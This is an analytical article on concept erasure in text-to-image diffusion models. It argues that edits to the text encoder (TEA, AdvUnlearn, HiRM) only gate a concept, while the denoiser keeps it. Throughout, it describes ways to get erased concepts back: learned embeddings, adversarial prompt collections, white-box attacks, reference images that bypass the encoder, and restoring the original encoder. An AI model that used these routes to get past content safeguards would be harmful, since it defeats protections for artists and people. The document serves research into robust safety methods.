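# Whether blocking a concept at a model's input removes the model's knowledge of it

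## How a text-to-image model takes its input, and what removal could mean

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images, and the models learn to imitate things that some people don't want imitated, such as a living painter's style or a private person's face. Concept erasure is any change that aims to stop a trained model from producing one chosen concept while leaving the rest intact. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) counts any meaningful thing a model can generate as a concept, including the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's style and abstract notions like freedom. According to *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), erasure appeals to developers because filters for training data miss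 a lot and retraining a large model whenever a problem turns up costs too much.

In the same paper, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images from the prompt "A photo of a parachute" with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model whose weights anyone can download. A standard image classifier recognized a parachute in 96.2% of them. After they treated the model with Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which retrains the image network, the figure fell to 0.0%. They then kept the treated weights unchanged but replaced the word "parachute" with a learned embedding, a vector that stands in for a word and that an optimizer fits to example pictures, and the figure rose to 94.2%.

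Whether the treated model had lost the parachute depends on what losing it means. The word no longer produced a parachute, but the model could apparently still draw one. This is uncertain because the example pictures may have contributed something. Pham and colleagues checked this and found that learned embeddings work much worse for concepts poorly represented in a model's training data.

### From prompt to picture

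Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a latent, a much smaller grid of numbers, and its decoder half turns latents back into pictures. A text encoder turns the prompt into conditioning vectors. Between them sits the denoiser, the network that does the drawing. Generation begins with a latent full of random numbers, the starting noise. At each step the denoiser estimates which part of the current latent is noise, and the sampling procedure takes some of that away. When the steps run out, the image decoder converts the result into a picture. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, condense all this into one line, which in slightly different letters reads

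$$\text{image} = \mathcal{D}\big(\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_T, \tau(y))\big),$$

with $y$ for the prompt, $\tau$ for the text encoder, $z_T$ for the starting noise, $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$ for the whole run of the denoiser and $\mathcal{D}$ for the image decoder.

The denoiser learns its job from a guessing exercise. Training takes the latent $z$ of a real image, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to a degree set by the timestep $t$, and gives the network the noisy latent $z_t$ along with the conditioning vectors $c=\tau(y)$ of the caption. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error:

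$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

To separate the noise from an image of a parachute, the network has to learn what parachutes look like. Some newer models predict something other than the noise. *S1-Omni-Image* (2026) explains that models in the Qwen-Image family predict a velocity, the difference between the clean latent and the noise. The inputs are the same, so the question about erasure is the same. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still describes the problem in terms of noise prediction.

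In the original design the conditioning vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q f(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

Here $f(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the noisy latent, and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each location in the image produces a query, and each piece of the prompt produces a key and a value. The location then receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. The matrices $W$ are part of the denoiser. A developer can therefore interfere with a word by changing the text encoder, which produces the conditioning vectors, or by changing $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn those vectors into keys and values.

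In practice the denoiser usually runs twice per step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the trick of comparing a prediction that uses the prompt with one that does not, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

A larger $w$ makes pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. The symbol $\varnothing$ is the null condition, which in models like Stable Diffusion is the text encoder's output for an empty prompt (*DiG-IN*, 2023). Changing the encoder can therefore change the null condition too, which affects pictures unrelated to the erased concept. To make the unprompted prediction possible, developers blank out some captions during training, one in ten in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). This matters for erasure because the denoiser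 was trained on some pictures without captions, and if the training set included parachutes, some of those pictures showed them.

Knowledge of how things look is mostly in the denoiser. Rombach and colleagues designed the autoencoder to drop detail the eye barely notices, and the denoiser to learn what images contain and how the parts fit together. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open system with a frozen 9-billion-parameter language model as text encoder, a frozen autoencoder, and a 5-billion-parameter denoiser that its developers trained from scratch. Because the other two parts were frozen, anything MOSS-Image learned about drawing from its roughly three billion training images must be stored in the denoiser.

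Newer denoisers also rely less on the text encoder to interpret the prompt. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, replaced the encoder's vectors for each word with an average taken over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. This removes everything the encoder had computed about the prompt as a whole. With Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, an automated judge still rated the pictures no worse than normal ones at least about 65% of the time on most benchmarks. For two older models, the figures were 4% and 0.2%. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model usually used to test erasure, has the older kind of denoiser, so erasure results on it may not apply to newer models.

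### Where information enters

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, call the text encoder the "entry point" for meaning, both in models with cross-attention and in newer ones where text and image attend to each other in a single sequence. This is right for prompts, but a person can also give the model other kinds of input.

| Entry point | What someone can supply there | Does it go through the text encoder? |
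|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Words, or a learned embedding in place of a word | Yes |
| Conditioning vectors | Vectors from another encoder or from an optimizer | No |
| Starting noise | A chosen latent instead of a random one | No |
| Supplied image or mask | A picture to edit, a picture with a hole to fill (inpainting), a part-finished latent | Often not, or only in part |
| Added modules | An image-prompt adapter, which lets a picture serve as a prompt; a weight adapter (LoRA), a small set of trained weights beside the model's fixed ones | Usually not |
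| The weights | Further training on new pictures (fine-tuning) | No, and it can change the encoder as well |

The row for images has become more important because many current systems generate and edit with the same network. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), the picture to edit "completely bypasses" the language side and goes to the denoiser. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) sends a thumbnail to the encoder and the full picture to the denoiser. *AttnRouter* (2026) reports that, at a resolution of 1024 by 1024, the image side of one Qwen editing model's denoiser handles 4,096 tokens of noise and another 4,096 from the source picture. A block in the text encoder is not applied to any of these tokens. MOSS-Image is an exception, because a separate language model converts reference pictures into a text specification and only the text reaches the denoiser.

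Qwen-Image-2.0 has a module that rewrites short requests into detailed ones before they reach the encoder. A user could describe the canopy above a skydiver without naming it, and the module could add the word "parachute". A filter that checked only what the user typed would miss the added word. The security principle of complete mediation addresses this kind of problem by requiring a check on every access to a protected resource.

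### How a detector scores erasure

A test of erasure picks an entry point, generates a batch of images and runs a detector over them. The share of images in which the detector finds the erased concept is the reproduction rate. Farashah and colleagues define the underlying quantity, which they call concept risk, as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\phi(M(p))\big],$$

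where $M$ is the model, $p$ is an input from the distribution $\mathcal{P}$, and $\phi$ equals 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 otherwise. Everything hangs on $\mathcal{P}$. Farashah and colleagues fill it with prompts, so a risk of zero covers prompts of the kind they sampled and no other entry point.

The detector varies with the concept. Pham and colleagues used a classifier for objects and a celebrity detector for faces. For artistic styles, they asked 50 people to rate on a five-point scale whether an image matched real works by the artist. The object classifier did well on parachutes but poorly on cassette players, which it found in only 6.4% of the untreated model's images. ESD lowered that rate to 0.2% and a learned embedding raised it back to 6.2%, a nearly full recovery that is clear only from comparison with the rate before erasure.

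Different measures of erasure can also give conflicting results. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) scored seven erasure methods with classifiers and with CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text. One method trains the model directly away from the concept. On plain prompts, classifiers recognized the concept in 0.6% of its images, the second-lowest rate, but the method also had the highest CLIP similarity to the concept it was meant to erase. It did the most collateral damage too, with classifiers recognizing unrelated concepts in 52.2% of its images, against 75.0% for the least damaging method. Erasure scores have to be reported with scores on unrelated concepts, because a model that draws nothing recognizable would pass any erasure test.

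### Gates and removal

A path is any route by which an input, an added component or a weight change can lead the model to produce the concept. A gate is a change that blocks the concept on one input route but leaves the machinery behind that route able to produce it. Removal is a change after which the model cannot produce the concept by any path, unless someone supplies the concept from outside. The exception is necessary because a capable model that has never seen a parachute will learn to draw one if given enough photos and training, so without the exception no model would count as lacking the concept.

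"We erased parachutes" can mean that parachutes no longer appear when a prompt names them, or that the model can no longer produce them. Blocking the concept at the input is enough for the first claim, but the second requires removing it from the model. The literature doesn't use one meaning consistently. Kim and Qi write of removing concepts from a model's generative capability, but their formal goal is that a prompt containing the concept should not yield an image of it. Lu and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the model should not generate the concept under any circumstances and should keep no residual knowledge of it.

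It is easy to see why the claim about naming does not imply the claim about ability. Suppose a developer changes only the text encoder, so that "parachute" now produces the conditioning vectors for "empty sky". Write $G$ for everything behind the encoder, and let

$$h(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(G(c))\big]$$

be the chance that conditioning vectors $c$ lead to a parachute. Farashah and colleagues use this function in their own analysis and note that it stays fixed while the encoder changes, because $G$ does. The edit moves the word to a place where $h$ is low. The places where $h$ is high are all still there, and anyone who hands $G$ the old vectors gets the old parachute. No experiment is needed to establish this much. Experiments become necessary once the developer edits the denoiser itself, because then $h$ changes too, and the question is whether it fell everywhere or only around the word.

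If a model produces another picture in place of the parachute, the concept may be gone, or the prompt may merely have stopped reaching it. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent image from a random string of letters, so a landscape would appear in either case. They distinguish "guidance-based avoidance", which steers generation elsewhere and may leave the knowledge in place, from "destruction-based removal", which makes the concept itself unlikely. This is close to the difference between a gate and removal, although their terms describe how a method works, while "gate" and "removal" describe what the model can still do afterwards.

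The difference between a gate and removal matters most to someone who releases weights. Whoever downloads them controls every entry point in the table above, so a gate stops only people who don't bother to go around it. It would not fulfil a promise "to permanently remove" concepts from the weights, the kind Pham and colleagues quote from 2023. The operator of a hosted service is in a better position, since users get only the entry points the operator builds. If the service accepts only text, a good gate may be most of what it needs, perhaps with a filter on finished images, though Xie and colleagues warn that people can get around those filters too. If the service also accepts reference pictures, the operator has to check that route separately. For an artist who asked for the erasure, a gate means that strangers can no longer get the style by typing the artist's name. The artist may have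 wanted the model to be unable to paint that way at all, which is removal, or may have wanted the paintings taken out of the training. Xie and colleagues class the last of these as machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training images and which they connect with the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. Even a model that had lost the style could still have skills it learned partly from those paintings.

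## Suppressing a concept in the text encoder

The simplest way to block a concept at the input is to change only the text encoder. Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), developed by Farashah and colleagues, retrains the encoder until prompts that name a concept produce much the same conditioning vectors as prompts that don't. It leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so any suppression TEA achieves comes from changing the denoiser's input. This makes TEA a good test of how much input blocking can achieve.

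### How TEA retrains the encoder

TEA learns from pairs of prompts, one that names the concept and another, the anchor, that describes a similar scene without it. For parachutes, a pair might be "a parachute over a desert" and "a clear sky over a desert". Farashah and colleagues used a language model to write their pairs. Most of their experiments erase nudity, using 50 concept prompts with five anchors each, or 250 pairs. They used 20 concept prompts for an artist's style and ten for a celebrity, also with five anchors each.

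The encoder produces one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, a much smaller network, the discriminator, takes these vectors one at a time and estimates the probability that each came from a concept prompt. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to make it more accurate and updating the encoder so that the discriminator misclassifies concept vectors as anchor vectors. If the discriminator ends up doing no better than chance, it can no longer distinguish the vectors for the parachute prompt from those for the clear sky. The method is meant to leave the denoiser unable to distinguish them either.

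An encoder could also defeat the discriminator by making all prompts look alike, which would ruin the model. The preservation loss penalizes this. It compares each anchor vector with the one the original encoder gave for the same token, and grows with the angle between them. For a single token of each kind, the encoder's loss is

$$L = -\lambda_{\text{adv}}\log\big(1-D(h^{c})\big) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\big(1-\cos(h^{a}_{\text{new}},\,h^{a}_{\text{orig}})\big),$$

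where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate, $h^c$ is a vector from a concept prompt, and $h^a_{\text{new}}$ and $h^a_{\text{orig}}$ are the current and original vectors for an anchor token. The two weights $\lambda$ set how much erasure counts against preservation. The preservation term covers only the anchor prompts. It doesn't directly cover the empty prompt that supplies the null condition.

TEA aligns the vectors of all the words in a prompt, even those unrelated to the concept, because the encoder mixes information between positions. In "a parachute over a desert", for example, the vector for "desert" carries some information about the parachute. This information spreads only to later words in CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses, but it spreads in both directions in T5, which many newer models also use. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that named the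 concept, the average success rate of adversarial prompts rose from 1.14% to 11.76%. The wording of the anchors mattered less, with a success rate of 2.50% when the anchors were made by simply deleting the concept word.

Training runs through the pairs twice and takes about five seconds on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. ESD, which retrains the denoiser, takes about 40 minutes, according to the same paper.

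### What the bound covers

Farashah and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the method to work. They write the model as $M = G\circ\tau$, the encoder $\tau$ followed by $G$, everything behind it. TEA replaces $\tau$ with a retrained encoder $\tau_\theta$ and keeps $G$. Let $\mathcal{P}_c$ be a distribution of prompts that name the concept and $\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}$ a distribution of prompts free of it. The bound is

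$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_c}(M_\theta)\;\le\;\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{P}_{\neg c}}(M_\theta)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}}\big(D_\theta^{\neg c},\,D_\theta^{c}\big).$$

The risk $\mathcal{R}$ is, as before, the chance that a prompt from the distribution yields the concept. $D_\theta^{c}$ and $D_\theta^{\neg c}$ are the conditioning vectors that the retrained encoder produces for the two kinds of prompt. The last term, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$, measures how well a classifier could tell the two kinds of vector apart. It is twice the difference between the rates at which the best classifier in some family $\mathcal{H}$ labels each kind as "concept". It is 0 when no classifier in the family does better than guessing and 2 when one of them separates the vectors perfectly.

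The proof applies thresholds to $h(z)$, the chance that conditioning vectors $z$ lead to a picture of the concept. For any threshold $t$, testing whether $h(z)$ exceeds $t$ is a classifier, and the bound assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains it. The share of concept vectors above the threshold can therefore differ from the share of concept-free vectors above it by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}}$. Averaging each share over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the average of $h$ for that group of vectors, which is its risk. The two risks therefore also differ by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}}$.

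Suppose concept-free prompts produce a parachute 1% of the time and $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0.1. Prompts that ask for a parachute can then produce one at most $0.01+0.05=0.06$, or 6%, of the time. If $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ were 2, the bound would be 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Nobody has measured the $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ in the formula. As a stand-in, Farashah and colleagues averaged each prompt's vectors and trained linear classifiers to separate the two kinds of prompt. TEA made the two kinds harder to separate at every encoder layer, especially the last ones, while concept prompts stayed easy to tell from unrelated captions. This supports their account of how the method works. But the family in the proof has to include thresholds on $h$, and computing $h$ means running the whole denoiser, which is highly nonlinear and could respond to a difference that a linear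 classifier misses. The evidence that TEA's risk is low therefore has to come from testing it with prompts.

The bound also applies to the average risk across prompts. A risk of 0.06 could mean that every prompt gets past the block 6% of the time, or that 6% of prompts always do. The difference matters to someone trying to get around the block, because in the second case they could reuse any prompt that worked once.

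A larger gap is that the bound, though correct, covers only prompts that have passed through the retrained encoder. TEA leaves $h$ unchanged, and better training wouldn't alter this. Farashah and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, their training game has an equilibrium at which the vectors for concept and anchor prompts have identical distributions. At that equilibrium, $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is 0, and a prompt for a parachute is no more likely to produce one than a prompt for a clear sky. But the original encoder's vectors for a parachute would still produce one.

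### How well it holds against prompts

TEA is very effective at blocking concepts requested through prompts. Farashah and colleagues tested nudity erasure on three published collections of adversarial prompts, which automated tools wrote to get a concept past a block. On average, these prompts succeeded 92.58% of the time with the untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4, 32.62% with ESD, and 1.14% with TEA. On 4,703 ordinary user prompts from another benchmark, TEA reduced nudity detections by more than 99%. Its images of other things matched their prompts slightly less well, with a CLIP score of 30.72 compared with 31.45 for the untreated model.

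The method worked less well on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, but it still cut average attack success from 42.79% to 7.49%. The only two other methods compared on this model both left it at about 25%, though they did less damage to unrelated pictures.

Farashah and colleagues also ran white-box tests, in which the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients to search for a prompt that works. After they used TEA to erase ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one such attack succeeded in 4% of cases, compared with 92% against ESD and 38% against GLoCE, a method that adds switched modules to the denoiser. Two other encoder methods scored 6%, but the test used 50 images, so they differ from TEA by one image and the ranking among encoder methods means little. The gap between TEA and ESD is large. When the prompt named an erased celebrity, at least 96.8% of TEA's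 pictures still contained a face, whereas ESD's share fell as low as 66.0%, so part of ESD's apparent success on ordinary prompts came from pictures with nobody in them.

The evidence on style is weaker. The visual distance between the treated and untreated models' pictures was 0.40 on prompts that mentioned Van Gogh and 0.18 on prompts that mentioned other artists. This shows that the edit mostly affected its intended target, but not that the new pictures had lost the style, because a picture can change a good deal and still look like a Van Gogh.

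The retrained encoders also work in a model they were not trained with. FLUX.1-dev, from a different developer, uses two encoders of the same kinds as Stable Diffusion 3.5. When Farashah and colleagues loaded the retrained versions into it without further training, average attack success fell from 66.24% to 24.51%. On Ring-A-Bell, one of the three collections, 48.10% of attacks still succeeded. These figures depend heavily on the detector, which had flagged pictures of clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. According to a second model that judged the same images, the retrained encoders cut the rate on Ring-A-Bell from 46.84% to 16.46% and left it below 1% on the other two collections.

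Farashah and colleagues consider attackers who interact with the model only through its inputs, either by writing prompts or by using the weights to optimize them. They explicitly exclude anyone who changes the weights, and name resistance to fine-tuning as future work. In practice, the inputs are text, and none of the paper's fourteen appendices contains a test in which someone supplies a picture.

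### Other edits to the encoder

Before TEA, *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which also works on the encoder and trains it directly against attacks. In each round, an optimizer searches for a short addition to the prompt that makes the current model draw the concept again. The encoder then learns to steer the denoiser away from the concept even with that addition in place. A second loss term keeps the denoiser's predictions close to the original ones on 243 prompts about other things. Searching for a new attack in every round is slow, and Farashah and colleagues put the total time at about 15 hours.

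Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the encoder and the denoiser by applying the same training to each. With nudity as the concept, a prompt attack succeeded 64.79% of the time after they trained the denoiser and 21.13% after they trained the encoder, at nearly the same image quality. When they applied ESD's training goal to the encoder instead of the denoiser, attack success fell from 73.24% to 3.52%, but general image quality collapsed. The encoder strongly affects the output, so training it to remove a concept can easily damage the model's other images.

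For everyday concepts, the same attack got a church past AdvUnlearn in 6% of cases, a parachute in 14% and Van Gogh's style in 2%, compared with 60%, 58% and 36% for ESD. Learned embeddings succeeded against AdvUnlearn more often than any of the text attacks, in 36% of cases for churches and 48% for parachutes. These embeddings still pass through the retrained encoder, so it fails to block many attacks even on input it processes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger space that such an attack can search, and note that the technique can also represent objects a model has never seen.

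AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder as a whole. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, change only the first of CLIP's stacked processing blocks. Their method, HiRM, sets its goal at the other end of the encoder, on the output of the last block:

$$L=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(L)}-c\,s_t\big\rVert^2$$

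Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the last block's vector for token $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, $c$ is a scaling constant and $s_t$ is the vector that should replace the original. The replacement can be a random direction or the encoding of a broader category, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Training changes the first block until the last block's output is close to the replacement.

The separation is based on earlier research suggesting that the first block handles individual visual attributes and that the meaning of a whole phrase forms only in the last ones. When Lee and colleagues set the goal on an early block instead, one variant erased more thoroughly but lowered the CLIP score for unrelated pictures from about 31 to 18.7. With the goal on the last block, the score was 30.1. On a benchmark of painting styles and objects, the category version of HiRM kept the erased style and the erased object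 each out of 96.2% of pictures. Other styles remained recognizable in 92.7% of pictures and other objects in 97.8%.

HiRM also transfers to FLUX.1-dev, where it cut the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 88.42% to 37.89%. FLUX.1-dev takes a summary of the prompt from CLIP and the word-by-word sequence from T5. HiRM changes only CLIP, so the name of the erased concept still reaches the denoiser through T5. EraseAnything, which fine-tunes FLUX's denoiser, cut the success rate on the same prompts to 29.47%, and the two methods together cut it to 3.16%, so each evidently blocks many prompts that the other lets through. Lee and colleagues also tested HiRM on Stable Diffusion with part-finished images, and the model completed the erased object in 9.4% of cases.

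Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, leave all the encoder's weights alone and insert an extra block between its layers. The block is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector $e$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary,

$$e\approx\sum_{\rho} z^{\rho} f_{\rho},$$

where at most $K$ of the strengths $z^\rho$ differ from zero. To erase a celebrity, Tian and colleagues list the features that the celebrity's name activates most strongly and strike out those that names and phrases worth keeping also activate. The block turns down whatever is left on the list and reassembles the vector. It also has a switch. The error in reassembling a vector turns out to differ sharply between target concepts and others, so the block uses it to decide whether to act, and otherwise passes the original vector through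 untouched.

This method blocks chosen concepts in the text encoder precisely. With 50 celebrities erased at once, a celebrity detector recognized none of them in the generated pictures. It recognized 100 other celebrities in 89.1% of pictures, the same as for the untreated model, compared with only 2.8% for AdvUnlearn. A white-box prompt attack on nudity erasure succeeded 12.61% of the time, against 21.13% for AdvUnlearn. Blocking another concept requires adding its features to the list, but no new training.

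### The case for editing the encoder

Xie and colleagues point out that most text-to-image models rely on a CLIP encoder, so edits to it are lightweight and often work across models. Kim and Qi agree that the edits carry over, but in early 2025 they thought retraining an encoder required a large, carefully chosen dataset. TEA used 250 machine-written pairs, which suggests that this is no longer true, at least for the concepts tested.

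Another argument for editing the text encoder rests on where models keep information. Farashah et al. and Lee et al. both build on causal tracing by Samyadeep Basu et al. Causal tracing disturbs the signal from the prompt, then restores it at one place at a time to find where this brings back the right picture. The effect was concentrated in the first block of CLIP's text encoder but spread over many layers of the denoiser. An edit can cut a concentrated signal with little collateral damage, whereas cutting a spread-out one means changing many weights that also have other functions.

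Zhang and colleagues found partial support for this in a harder setting. Retraining only the encoder's first layer was enough to resist attacks on objects and styles, but nudity required more layers. Lee and colleagues treat nudity as a more abstract concept, which a model infers from context such as posture. Some concepts therefore seem to be more localized than others. The tracing also used CLIP with an older denoiser, and results from Spingarn and colleagues suggest that its findings may not apply to newer denoisers.

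Even where the argument holds, it applies only to the signal from the prompt. Tracing finds the part of the model through which the word "parachute" affects the picture, not the part that stores how a canopy and its lines look. Evidence from how these systems are trained indicates that most of that knowledge is in the denoiser. Tian and colleagues overlook this distinction when they argue that the text embedding plays the dominant role in determining what a picture shows, and that erasing a concept there is "sufficient to prevent" it from appearing. Their premise is reasonable, and their results support it, when a picture's content comes from the prompt. It doesn't apply when the content comes from somewhere else, such as a reference photo.

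### Putting the original encoder back

TEA changes a model from $G\circ\tau_0$ to $G\circ\tau_\theta$, where $\tau_0$ is the original encoder and $\tau_\theta$ is the treated one. Putting $\tau_0$ back restores the original model, with the same weights and the same reproduction rate on every prompt, however thorough the training was. The same is true of AdvUnlearn and HiRM, and removing Tian and colleagues' block also restores the original model. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original encoder is part of a public download.

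Zhang and colleagues made the relevant comparison, though for another purpose. They wanted to know whether an encoder that AdvUnlearn had trained with Stable Diffusion 1.4 would protect other models too. They plugged it into three of them without changing the denoisers, and measured how often a prompt attack produced nudity:

| Denoiser | Attack success with the original encoder | Attack success with AdvUnlearn's encoder |
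|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

The table shows how much protection the edited encoder gives and, read from right to left, the effect of putting the original encoder back. Each row uses the same denoiser in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the encoder. One of the main selling points of these methods is that an edited encoder can easily be moved into other models, but the unedited encoder can be moved just as easily.

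The table also shows why portability is limited. The function $h$ belongs to the denoiser. AdvUnlearn moved certain words to conditioning vectors from which Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely draws the concept. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is similar enough to respond the same way, but DreamShaper's denoiser is less similar and apparently still draws the concept from many of those vectors.

*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning (2024)* draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of transfer. It retrains parts of the encoder on a few images and states that once a concept is gone from the encoder, "the concept is also erased from the model using the same text encoder". In the accompanying pictures, the Eiffel Tower is missing when the model uses the edited encoder and appears when it uses the unedited one. The statement is right about the edited encoder and denoiser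 together, as long as the input is a prompt. It is not right about the denoiser alone, because the pictures show that the denoiser can still draw the tower.

Restoring the original text encoder lets the treated model draw a parachute again, using a denoiser that was in the model all along. A defender of these methods might object that the encoder comes from outside the treated model, and that a model doesn't fail the test of removal when somebody supplies the concept. CLIP's encoder does contain some information about how things look, since it was trained on captioned pictures, so restoring it supplies more than a bare label. But it outputs only conditioning vectors, and the ability to turn them into a picture of a parachute is in the denoiser. MOSS-Image, for example, could already encode the word "parachute" in full before its denoiser was trained, but it couldn't draw anything.

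## Editing how the denoiser responds to a prompt

An edit to the denoiser changes weights in the network that generates the image, so restoring the original text encoder does not undo it. The edit also changes $h$, the chance that given conditioning vectors lead to the concept, though perhaps only for vectors near those for the concept's name. Xie and colleagues classify these methods by whether they intervene in cross-attention or deeper in the denoiser, but the inputs a method trains on matter at least as much.

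### Erased Stable Diffusion

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD in 2023, and several methods from 2026 still use its training target. The goal is to make an image less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, write this as

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)}{p(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of generating image $x$, $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows concept $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, $p(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. A denoiser's noise prediction corresponds, up to a scaling factor, to the slope of the log probability. Taking logarithms and then slopes therefore turns the goal into a target for the noise prediction:

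$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

ESD computes its training target using classifier-free guidance with the prompt and the null condition exchanged. Ordinary guidance exaggerates whatever the word "parachute" adds to the prediction, while ESD subtracts it. A frozen copy of the original model computes the target, and a second copy learns to output it when given the conditioning vectors for "parachute". The method needs no example pictures.

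The formula for $p_{\text{new}}$ contains no prompt, so it describes a model that rarely draws parachutes whatever the input. But training enforces this target only when the prompt names the concept, so a denoiser that hit the target for "parachute" and behaved exactly as before on all other inputs would have a loss of zero. Pham and colleagues found something close to this when they tried vectors at different distances from the one for "Van Gogh". ESD blocked the style for nearby vectors, but the model still generated it from vectors further away.

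ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoiser. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the latter at about 816 million weights, or about three quarters of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Every input passes through these weights, so ESD-u's effect can spread beyond the word, although the loss doesn't require this. Lu and colleagues found that a prompt attack brought the concept back in 21.0% of images with ESD-x and 16.6% with ESD-u, averaged over ten objects and three art styles.

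Even ordinary prompts get past ESD fairly often if they are varied enough. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write prompts for each concept, kept those for which the original model drew the concept five times out of five, and tested a random 200 of these. After ESD-u, a classifier still found a church in 27% of the pictures made from the church prompts, and a parachute in 10% of those made from the parachute prompts.

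### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from an overlapping group, doesn't train anything. It solves for new versions of $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that turn conditioning vectors into keys and values. For each matrix $W$, it picks the replacement $W'$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert W'c_i-Wc_i^{*}\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert W'c_j-Wc_j\rVert^2.$$

The set $E$ holds the concepts to erase. Each $c_i$ is the vector for one of them, and $c_i^{*}$ is the vector for whatever should take its place, such as "sky" for "parachute". The set $P$ holds concepts to preserve. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

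$$W'=\Big(\sum_{E}Wc_i^{*}c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}Wc_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

Li and colleagues timed the edit at 1.4 seconds. The edit changes 32 matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which together contain 19 million weights, under 2% of the model.

A small example shows what the edit does. Suppose there are three possible inputs, $e_1$ for "parachute", $e_2$ for "sky" and $e_3$ for some phrase about skydiving, and that the matrix has two outputs. The denoiser draws a parachute from $(1,0)$ and empty sky from $(0,1)$. The original matrix sends $e_1$ to $(1,0)$, $e_2$ to $(0,1)$ and $e_3$ to $(1,0)$. The developer wants to remap $e_1$ to $(0,1)$ and preserve the other two. Since the inputs are perpendicular and of length one, the second bracket in the solution is the identity matrix, and the new matrix simply lists the desired outputs as its columns:

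$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The edit meets its objective exactly, with zero error on all three inputs. "Parachute" now gives sky, but $W'e_3$ is still $(1,0)$, so the skydiving phrase still gives a parachute. To make $(1,0)$ unreachable, the developer would have to remap $e_3$ as well. If $e_3$ also went to $(0,1)$, every input would produce some multiple of $(0,1)$, and the model would draw sky for the skydiving phrase too.

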